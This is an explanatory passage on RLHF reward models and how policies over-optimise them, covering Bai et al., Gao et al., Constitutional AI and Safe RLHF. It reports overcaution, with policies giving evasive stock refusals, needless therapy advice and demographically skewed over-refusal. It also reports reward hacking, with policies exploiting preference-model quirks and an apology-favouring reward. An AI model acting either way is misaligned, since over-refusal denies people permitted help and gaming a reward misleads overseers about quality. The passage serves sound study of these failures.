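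### The imbalance in RLHF

The policy was trained on 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model. Its reward was the preference model's score minus 0.001 times the KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might not be needed at all. In practice, little except the length of training limited how far the policy could raise the score.

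Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To find out why, Bai and colleagues tracked the policy's scores on helpfulness prompts and red-team prompts separately, and compared each with the scores of replies in the matching comparison data. The policy's score on red-team prompts had risen into the upper tail of the scores in the data, while its score on helpfulness prompts was still well inside the range. The team concluded that it had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

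Scores on different prompts have no common zero, so it was right to compare scores only on similar prompts. Scores in the upper tail do not prove over-optimisation, because a policy that handled harmful requests very well would also score there. The evidence that something had gone wrong was the therapy advice itself. The upper-tail scores do show that the preference model was scoring replies of a quality that was rare in its training data.

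Harmlessness probably reached that point first because it is easier to learn. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on a red-team prompt, and the policy only has to identify the request as harmful to give it, whereas being helpful requires it to produce a correct answer.

The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF. With a single reward score, that share partly substitutes for the missing weight w, since the policy gains more reward from improving on the prompts that appear most often. During the final run, the policy's probabilities did not come to agree any better with the harmlessness comparisons, and the team suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the cause. When workers judged the finished models on helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only for helpfulness to models trained for both aims, but the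 helpfulness-only models were far easier to red-team.

### No examples of a good refusal

Bai and colleagues blamed part of the tension on their instructions to red-teaming workers, who picked the more harmful reply and then continued from it, so each conversation got worse as it went on. After the first turn, the preference model was trained on choices between replies in conversations that had already gone wrong. It learned what to avoid, but never what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator" model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it.

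The team had workers pick the worse reply so that they could explore how badly the model could behave. Early trials had used the opposite rule, but some workers made errors because they found it confusing to provoke harm and then choose the less harmful reply. Even so, the team advised others to collect data in which workers mostly choose the better reply. Anthropic's next attempt, *Constitutional AI* (2022), addressed the problem by rewarding less evasive answers.

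An outside audit later put numbers on the gap. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the 42,000 replies labelled as the less harmful of their pair and sorted them by what they contained:

- 11.8% were acceptable: the assistant refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
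- 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse.

The auditors sorted the replies themselves, and the line between a refusal and a failure must sometimes be subjective. A harmful winner is not a labelling error either, since a preference model only has to rank one reply above another. But the figures support the 2022 diagnosis. If fewer than one in eight winning replies is something a developer would want an assistant to write, a policy trained to maximise this score has very few good replies to learn from, and an empty reply is better than most of the alternatives.

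Chehbouni and colleagues also found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, so a model can learn to treat these words as signs of danger. When they trained three older language models on the data, over-refusal differed between demographic groups. They object to papers that present such faults as an inevitable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues thought their data had made the tension worse, but they still expected it to be real, with caution reducing performance somewhat at the margin.

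### How the team handled the score

Preference model scores have an arbitrary zero, and Bai and colleagues took this into account when they tested for gender bias. They write that the scores "are not directly meaningful", so they never interpreted the score of a single sentence. Instead, they compared sentences that kept the occupation fixed and changed the word for the person. The scores differed at least as much between two words for the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend", as between matched female and male words, such as "mother" and "father", and the team found no substantial bias.

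When a plot included several preference models, Anthropic's researchers subtracted each model's average score on a few thousand held-out samples from its scores. They acknowledge in an appendix that different plots may use different samples, so curve heights can't be compared between plots. The subtraction removes one constant per preference model but leaves the constants that differ between prompts.

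Bai and colleagues trusted differences between scores because the preference model was well calibrated, but its calibration weakened at high scores, and its accuracy also fell when both replies scored high. They give three reasons. Good replies are harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores. The last reason would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, since a small gap in scores predicts that raters will split almost evenly. Whatever the cause, the score is least informative at the high end, where RLHF pushes the policy.

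#### Two halves of the data

To find when the score became unreliable, the team split the comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. One model (the train model) supplied the reward, and the other (the test model) scored the policy's outputs without affecting training. Their scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model's score rose above the test model's, which suggests that the policy was exploiting quirks of the comparisons used to train the reward model. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

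This method needs no new human labels, but it can miss errors that the two preference models share. Both models learned from the same pool of workers, with the same blind spots, and only the comparison data was split between them. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), even preference models with separate pretraining share some failures, and models that differ only in fine-tuning give less protection. The 150,000-sample mark is therefore best read as the latest point at which trouble began.

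In the same runs, reward rose for much of training in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size ε to the starting model. The divergence is at its minimum of zero before the change, so it grows in proportion to ε². The average reward is not at a maximum there, so the gain in reward is proportional to ε, and therefore to the square root of the divergence. Doubling the gain thus takes about four times the divergence.

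#### The workers' verdict

As a stricter test, workers compared snapshots of the final policies from different points in training, and the team converted the preference model's predicted gains to Elo points. The workers' votes showed an improvement, but it was significantly smaller than predicted.

Much of the excess came from the prompts. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the workers' test, the models under comparison wrote every earlier reply too. When the team scored the workers' actual conversations, the predicted gains shrank considerably. The team then recalculated the ratings as if the reply with the higher preference model score had always won, which made little further difference. This check is imperfect because it compares noiseless choices with the workers' noisy ones. The remaining excess probably reflected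 a real difference between the preference model's scores and the workers' preferences.

Another possible source of error is the assumption that leads add up, which Bai and colleagues expected to overstate large leads. The assumption can fail, as their comparison with professional writers shows. Workers preferred the assistant trained for both aims to the writers 56% of the time (a lead of about 42 Elo points) and the helpfulness-only assistant to the writers 51% of the time (about 7 points). Yet the helpfulness-only assistant had the higher rating in the direct helpfulness tests. The team attributed the reversal to the writers' prompts, which differed from the workers' usual conversations.

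To address an unreliable score, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's replies, retrained the preference model and repeated the process. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, workers clearly preferred a policy trained on a mixture that included these newer replies. But this test and all the data from the RLHF policies covered only helpfulness, so there were no new comparisons for harmlessness, where the policy had already moved outside the range of the existing ones.

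### Gao, Schulman and Hilton on over-optimisation

Human votes are too expensive to collect at hundreds of points in training. Six months later, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI replaced the humans with a large preference model, called the gold model. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them and optimised policies against the proxies. They could then use the gold score to check whether a higher proxy score meant a better answer, without more human votes.

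They also had to make the scores comparable, in three steps:

1. They shifted each preference model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. Every reported score is then a gain over the baseline.
2. They divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, which sets the unit. The paper doesn't specify whether this is the spread within prompts or over all answers.
3. They rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. The gold model had always marked its higher-scoring answer as the winner, and labels without any disagreement leave the proxy's unit undetermined.

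All this happened after the experiments. The unit can't affect best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty to weigh the reward against, so the unit probably made no difference in those either.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

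reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. In both curves, α sets the early gain and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and return to zero at d = 5, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it also held for the data they had not used to choose it.

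One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answer that a small proxy picked as the number of candidates grew:

| Candidates | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
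| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the right answer highest among ten candidates, but not among a hundred. Gao and colleagues note that results for single prompts are much more erratic than the averages. The last row also shows a weakness of the method. The gold score comes from just another preference model, and here it is higher for the pothole than for the sponge.

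Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute its decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

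Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted like stopping early, and at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without it, though this may depend on the training settings.

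These experiments had one aim, the general quality of answers to instructions, and did not directly measure harmlessness, but they help explain the 2022 assistant. If helpfulness and harmlessness each have a curve of this kind, the two peaks need not coincide, and a single training run can be past the peak for harmlessness but short of the peak for helpfulness.

### What later work changed

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Reward models that reason in text before giving a verdict haven't removed the problem either. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they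 did better on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√(the smaller of log M and K).

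Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. They measured each gain relative to the starting policy's average score on the same prompt, which cancels the arbitrary constants, and divided it by a fixed standard deviation of gold scores. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the finding that gains grow slowly is better supported than the exact formula. Under the √log M rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only about a quarter. The rule also implies that a policy's distance from its starting model should grow only with the logarithm of M. They have not yet tested any of this with human raters or a trained policy.

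Repeated retraining, the remedy of Bai and colleagues, has held up fairly well. Gao and colleagues had worked out what to expect from it. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the constants stay the same, the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained whatever they tried. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds helped most. Restarting each round from the original model, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the safe choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage.

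The stock reply has also reappeared in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. An unbounded score strengthens the incentive for such a habit because the reward can keep rising. Bai and colleagues had remarked that there was "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, and suggested punishing bad replies more heavily. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of transforming the score and concluded that the reward should have a limit, rising quickly at first and then flattening out. Their method subtracts a reference value from the score and passes the result through a sigmoid. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, it consistently beat the other transformations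 they tried.

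## Constitutional AI and the problem of evasive answers

In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* described an assistant trained to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The researchers wrote two lists of 16 principles, one for revising replies and one for comparing them, and had language models apply both. They wanted to get rid of evasive answers, which refuse a request without explaining why. When asked "What is the best career path if you're a woman?", their assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness replied that it was unable to respond, while the new assistant discussed careers.

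### Training on revised replies

The process started from a 52-billion-parameter assistant that the team had trained with RLHF for helpfulness only.

1. The assistant answered a red-team prompt. Asked for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
2. An instruction drawn at random from the first list told it to criticise its answer. It wrote that hacking was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal.
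3. A matching instruction told it to rewrite the answer. The new version advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 until it had written four revisions.

The team did this for 182,831 red-team prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a language model. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the revisions. To keep it helpful, they also trained it on the helpful assistant's replies to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

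The first revision usually removed most of the harm. A preference model trained on human labels gave each further revision a higher harmlessness score and a lower helpfulness score. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models revised almost as well without them. But the revisions were rarely evasive, so they provided examples of good replies to harmful requests, which the 2022 harmlessness data had lacked.

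### Labelling harmlessness with a language model

The fine-tuned model then wrote two replies to each red-team prompt. A second language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, one principle from the second list, and the two replies as options A and B. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label, which could be 70% for one reply and 30% for the other.

The team mixed these 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one preference model on the mixture, and ran RLHF as before. Harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of the mixture, up from 27% for the April 2022 assistant.

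This policy could also be over-trained. It then became too harsh with some users, or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-team prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage preachy or overreacting replies seemed to help.

### Why the team limited the labels to 40–60%

In a variant of the method, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually named the better reply at the end of its reasoning, which pushed the label close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The team therefore raised every label below 40% to 40% and lowered every label above 60% to 60%. This helped more than limits of 20% and 80%, which had helped slightly.

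A confident label produces a large score gap because the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds, whether the odds come from a single AI label or a set of human votes. That gap is 0.41 points for a 60% label, 1.39 for 80%, 6.9 for 99.9% and infinite for 100%. A 60% label has the same average effect as ten human votes split six to four, so it artificially supplies the disagreement that keeps scores finite.

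Clamping limits the gap between the scores of two compared replies, not the scores themselves, so a policy can still earn a high score with a reply better than any in the data. Clamping also discards information, because a near-certain judgement and a 60% judgement get the same label. When the feedback model did not reason step by step, the team used its own probabilities as labels. These were fairly well calibrated and worked much better than labels of 0 and 1.

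Human helpfulness labels stayed at 0 or 1, so clamping the harmlessness labels shrinks differences in harmlessness scores relative to differences in helpfulness scores. When one preference model is trained on both, this should tilt the policy towards helpfulness. But the assistant trained on clamped labels was slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the one trained without step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because reasoning improved the labels.

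Extreme labels don't always make an assistant worse. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reused the 40–60% limit on AI labels when training one 175-billion-parameter assistant. When training another, they rounded the AI labels to 0 or 1 to match the human helpfulness labels, and crowdworkers found it nearly as helpful and harmless as the first.

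### The crowdworkers' comparisons

The team evaluated the 52-billion-parameter assistants with the same kind of crowdworker test as in April 2022. Workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so each model received two Elo scores. The team collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots. If every comparison was between two of these snapshots, each snapshot took part in about 680 harmlessness comparisons on average. With 680 independent votes against an equally good opponent, a rating would be accurate to within about 26 Elo points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since votes from the same conversation are not independent.

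The main plot shows harmlessness scores against helpfulness scores, with a curve for each training run. The two assistants trained on human labels, one for helpfulness only and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness, show a trade-off. The assistants trained on AI labels are less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. In an April 2023 summary of *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic called this a Pareto improvement over standard RLHF.

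### What happens when raters penalise evasion

The summary omits a change in the workers' instructions. In the tests of the earlier assistant, they had chosen the more harmless reply. Now they were also told to prefer the reply that was less evasive and explained the problem when both were equally harmless.

The new instruction can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model refuses every red-team prompt with a stock phrase, while another explains its refusal 95% of the time and gives a harmful answer the other 5%. If workers judge only by harm and choose at random when replies are equally safe, the first model wins 52.5% of comparisons and leads by 17 Elo points. Under the new instruction it wins only 5% and trails by about 511 points, although it never gives a harmful answer. The harmlessness score now includes some of what most people would call helpfulness, and that alone makes the two aims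 look more compatible.

The assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness had learned from comparisons collected under the old instruction, which probably rewarded evasive answers. The new test penalised it for such answers. Its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, and the team suspected that it was becoming more evasive. Its lead over the helpfulness-only assistant was also much smaller than in the April 2022 paper.

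Harmlessness scores from the two papers therefore cannot be compared directly. The team had changed both the instruction and the supplier of crowdworkers, from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to Surge AI, and the pretrained models were better. Comparisons within the new paper are safer because the same instruction applied to every model, but they measure harm and evasiveness together.

Other teams have made the opposite choice, or a more extreme version of the same one. The rating guide for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a study of models that read images as well as text, gives a refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six ways of judging harm in 76 red-teaming studies. It reproduces a widely cited rule that counts an attack as failed if the reply contains any phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but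 also "never" and "Hello!", so the rule would count an attack as failed even if the model said "Hello!" and then gave bomb-making instructions.

Without an explicit instruction, raters must decide for themselves how to treat a cautious answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which raters could defensibly give an answer a low rating for being "evasively non-committal" or judge it by another standard. Anthropic's instruction at least made the choice visible.

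### The harmfulness rating from 0 to 4

The team also used a measure that scored each model on its own. It came from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers tried to provoke one model and then rated their success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. About 50 of the 324 workers made some 80% of the attacks, so the scale largely reflects how those workers graded.

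*Constitutional AI* trained a language model to predict this rating from a whole conversation, then applied it to 64 hand-picked red-team prompts, averaging over 256 replies to each. Unlike a reward score, the rating has a fixed minimum and maximum, and a meaningful zero. But training with squared error makes the model predict an average, so a score of 1 may mean that every worker would have given a 1, or that a quarter would have given a 4 and the rest a 0.

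The two measures disagree about the assistant trained on human labels for both aims:

| Assistant (52 billion parameters) | Harmlessness Elo | Harmfulness rating during RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, helpfulness only | Falls late in training | Rises |
| Human labels, both aims | Falls late in training | Falls |
| Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness | Finishes well above its starting point | Falls |

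A stock refusal doesn't help the attacker, so it should get a rating near 0, but it lowers a model's score in the Elo test. Ganguli and colleagues had already found that the models hardest to red-team, which gave the least harmful of 16 replies, tended to be harmless by being evasive.

Kundu and colleagues found an even clearer reversal. They trained one assistant entirely on AI labels for the principle of doing what is best for humanity, with no helpfulness comparisons. On the 0–4 rating, it appeared the most harmless of their three assistants. In the crowdworkers' comparisons, its harmlessness fell late in training because it had become unhelpful and the workers were again penalising evasion. The team concluded that the two measures reflect different notions of harm and can give different results.

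In the table, the assistant trained on AI labels improved on both measures, which is good evidence that training made it less harmful. Its Elo lead over the assistant trained on human labels is weaker evidence that it is the less harmful of the two, because some of that lead comes from explaining its refusals.

*Constitutional AI* also warns that the ratings may be poorly calibrated because workers may grade by different standards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists two equivalent requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls that received harm ratings of 100 and 0. Comparisons avoid some of this inconsistency because a strict worker is strict about both replies.

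Relative and absolute measures can also diverge for reasons other than evasion. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that training on ChatGPT's labels raised a model's win rate with human judges but lowered the share of answers that people found satisfactory by 4.58%. It attributed the drop to ChatGPT's poor judgement of correctness on certain tasks.

### Was it the method, the labels or the instruction?

The AI-labelled assistant differed from the human-labelled one in who judged harm, which rules they followed, and which replies they judged. All three differences probably contributed, and the experiments in *Constitutional AI* cannot separate their effects. In a cleaner test, people would have labelled the same pairs of revised-style replies under the new instruction.

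The revisions alone do not explain the lead. The model trained on them was still more harmful by Elo before RLHF than the assistant trained on human labels for both aims, despite the penalty for that assistant's evasiveness. The large gain came during RLHF. Kundu and colleagues later skipped the revisions and started from a partly trained helpful assistant, and its harmfulness rating still fell during training on AI labels. Supervised training can contribute more in other settings. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that imitating a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning from AI labels, though it studied instruction-following in general.

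The closest test of the labels comes from Google. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took Anthropic's published pairs of replies and trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They used no revisions, and both policies started from the same model. Human raters then judged each answer on its own as harmless or harmful:

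| Policy | Harmless answers | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Human labels | 76% | 78% |
| AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The labels alone therefore accounted for a difference of 12 percentage points. Still, the AI-labelled reward model was slightly worse at predicting human choices on held-out harmlessness comparisons, at 69.7% against 72.1%. One possible reason is that the human labels were a poor guide to harmlessness, since many of the replies that human raters preferred in Anthropic's data were harmful. The design also doesn't account for evasion. A stock refusal counts as harmless, and Lee and colleagues trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the 88% doesn't measure how much helpfulness the safer policy lost.

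AI labels alone don't prevent evasion either. Kundu and colleagues trained one assistant without helpfulness comparisons, and it became evasive after about 250 training steps. A second assistant, whose preference model was trained on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, did not become evasive.

The wording of the principle also matters, as a small replication illustrates. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied the method to Meta's Llama 3-8B, with GPT-4o as the labeller and DPO in place of reinforcement learning. In the paper's worked example, a user asks about history's most effective bank robbers. One reply apologises and claims that answering would take too much research, while the other explains that robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o picked the apology when told to choose the less harmful reply in terms of toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias.

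The share of harmful requests that succeeded against Zhang's model fell from 71% to 42%, and its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Part of the drop in the MT-Bench score came from a fault in the training data. Many revisions ended in repeated emojis, and the model learned to repeat its closing pleasantries. Its score dropped by only 0.2 points for the first turn of a conversation but by 1.0 for the second, so the 9.8% is a poor estimate of how much helpfulness the model lost by becoming more harmless. Zhang did not train a version on human labels, so the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show which part of it reduced the harm.

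## Safe RLHF, which gives harm a zero point and a constraint

Anthropic's preference model of April 2022 gave each answer a single score for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its training data did not record whether an answer was safe or only safer than the other answer. In *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University trained separate preference models for helpfulness and harm, and had workers label every answer as safe or unsafe. They treated harmlessness as a constraint to satisfy rather than a score to maximise.

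### Separate labels for the same answers

The workers judged answers in two stages. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that begins to give advice counts as more helpful, because it does what the user asked, and the answer that refuses counts as more harmless.

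Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from different prompts. Safe RLHF collected both rankings for every pair of answers, so its helpfulness model also trains on harmful requests and learns to favour compliance with them. The harm model has to counteract this preference.

To test whether separating the two judgments helped, the team also had workers give a single overall preference for the first-round answers. Workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Random guessing would give 50%, so agreement was modest either way. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels, partly because they rejected any batch below that threshold, but fewer than 80% of the single ones. A policy trained on the single preferences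 became notably more helpful than the starting model, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

The helpfulness model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The harm model, called the cost model, gives higher scores to more harmful answers, and its loss has an extra part. For a pair in which workers found answer A more harmful than answer B, the loss is

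−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A × C(A)) − log σ(s_B × C(B)),

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two reward the model for giving unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative costs. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while a safe answer with the same cost adds 2.13.

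Dai and colleagues show that the extra terms still fit the Bradley-Terry model. They consider a hypothetical answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. The probability that workers would find answer A more harmful than the borderline answer is then σ(C(A) − 0) = σ(C(A)), which is the term for an unsafe label. If A is safe, the borderline answer should be the more harmful of the two, which has probability σ(−C(A)). Each safety label therefore acts as one more comparison, between the labelled answer and the hypothetical one.

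This removes the arbitrary constant. Adding 5 to every cost on one prompt leaves the comparison term unchanged, but it makes safe answers look unsafe and raises the loss. Since answers to every prompt are compared with the same imagined response, a cost of 0 means the same thing on every prompt, provided that workers judge safety by the same standard.

The team tested this by training a second harm model on the comparisons alone. With zero as the dividing line, it matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, compared with 95.62% for the full cost model. No other dividing line would have worked well either, because the costs of safe and unsafe answers overlapped almost completely, as one would expect if each prompt had its own constant. The labels also seem to have improved accuracy on the comparisons, which was 74.47% with them and 69.5% without.

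The cost scale still has no fixed unit, and a cost still reflects how much workers agree rather than how severe the harm is. A crude insult that everyone recognises as unsafe can therefore have a high cost. The team added a small penalty on squared scores to hold down large costs, but only in the second and third rounds.

### The limit and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted the policy to earn as much helpfulness reward as possible while every answer to every prompt had a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning cannot guarantee this for every possible answer, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

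maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to: average of C(x, y) ≤ limit.

To solve such problems, mathematicians use a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that puts a price on breaking the limit. The policy maximises

average R − λ × (average C − limit),

while λ moves in the direction that makes this quantity smaller. If the average cost is above the limit, a larger λ makes the quantity smaller without end, so no policy that breaks the limit can be a solution. If the average cost is below the limit, the smallest possible value is at λ = 0, and only helpfulness counts.

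A prompt with two possible answers shows where λ settles. Let the full answer lead the refusal by 2 points of reward, and let their costs be +1 and −1. The starting model gives each half the time, and the KL coefficient β is 1. The trained policy then gives the full answer with probability σ(2 − 2λ):

| λ | Share of full answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | +0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 |

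With a limit of 0, λ settles at 1. The policy then meets the limit exactly, and half of its answers are unsafe.

In practice, the team updated λ during training from a moving average of recent costs:

new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × (average C − limit).

With α = 0.04 and a limit of −3, as in the second and third rounds, an average cost of +1 raises λ from 1 to 1.17, and an average cost of −5 lowers it from 1 to 0.92. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ slow to recover after a long period with average cost below the limit. If λ has fallen to 0.1, an average cost of +1 raises it by less than 2% per update.

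The multiplier λ plays the same role as the weight w on a harmlessness score, except that training finds its value. The loss also divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so the policy in effect maximises a weighted average of the reward and the negative cost. A larger λ therefore raises the weight on harmlessness and lowers the weight on helpfulness, without changing the strength of the KL penalty.

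The automatic search for λ solves part of the problem of units. If every cost triples, a limit of 0 still allows exactly the same policies, and in the example λ settles at 1/3 instead of 1. But a limit of −3 would then be only as strict as −1 was before. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. They trained a new cost model for each round, so even the two limits of −3 may differ in strictness.

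### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. They trained it for three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers per prompt, workers labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models and then a new policy. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. Even so, the share of pairs in which both answers were unsafe fell from 44% in the first round to 6% in the third.

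Human raters and GPT-4 then compared the models' answers. The table shows Beaver-v3's Elo gains over Alpaca-7B, with the win rates they imply:

| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | +364 | 89% | +238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +245 | 80% | +268 | 82% |

Dai and colleagues describe the human raters and GPT-4 as almost consistent. Both sets of ratings show that helpfulness and harmlessness improved, but the odds in favour of Beaver-v3's helpfulness are about 8 to 1 in the human ratings and about 4 to 1 in GPT-4's. The ratings also differ on which quality improved more.

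GPT-4's harmlessness verdicts also reflect helpfulness, because it was instructed to give higher scores to answers that follow the user's instructions and, once an answer was safe, to look for more helpful information. Like Anthropic's instruction to penalise evasion, this makes helpfulness and harmlessness look more compatible than they may be.

The absolute measure, the share of answers that workers labelled harmful, is easier to interpret. It was 53.08% for Alpaca-7B and 2.45% for Beaver-v3. The labels came from people rather than from the cost model used in training, so the drop cannot be merely the result of the policy exploiting the cost model's errors.

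It is less clear what the models lost, because the evaluation prompts were mostly chosen for their relevance to safety and the study reports no separate test of over-refusal. One of its examples suggests that such a test would have found some over-refusal. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed arguments, which the team counted as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused and argued for equal access, which would probably have been less useful to a student preparing for a debate.

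### Comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained policies with what they call reward shaping, which replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight ν and uses the reward R − νC. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and compared the policies by win rate against Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights produced helpful but less harmless policies, and the three highest produced harmless but less helpful ones. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. The team attributes Safe RLHF's advantage to its multiplier, which can adjust during training.

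In theory, a constraint should not beat every fixed weight. Once λ has settled, the best policy under the constraint is also the best policy for the fixed weight ν = λ. The advantage must therefore come from what happens during training or from details of the comparison. For example, the team tried no weight between 2 and 5, and the fixed-weight reward, as printed, isn't divided by 1 + ν, so at a weight of 100 the KL penalty has almost no effect. The experiment shows that Safe RLHF found a good balance without a search over weights, which saves several training runs, but it is weaker evidence that no fixed weight could have matched it.

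### What an average can hide

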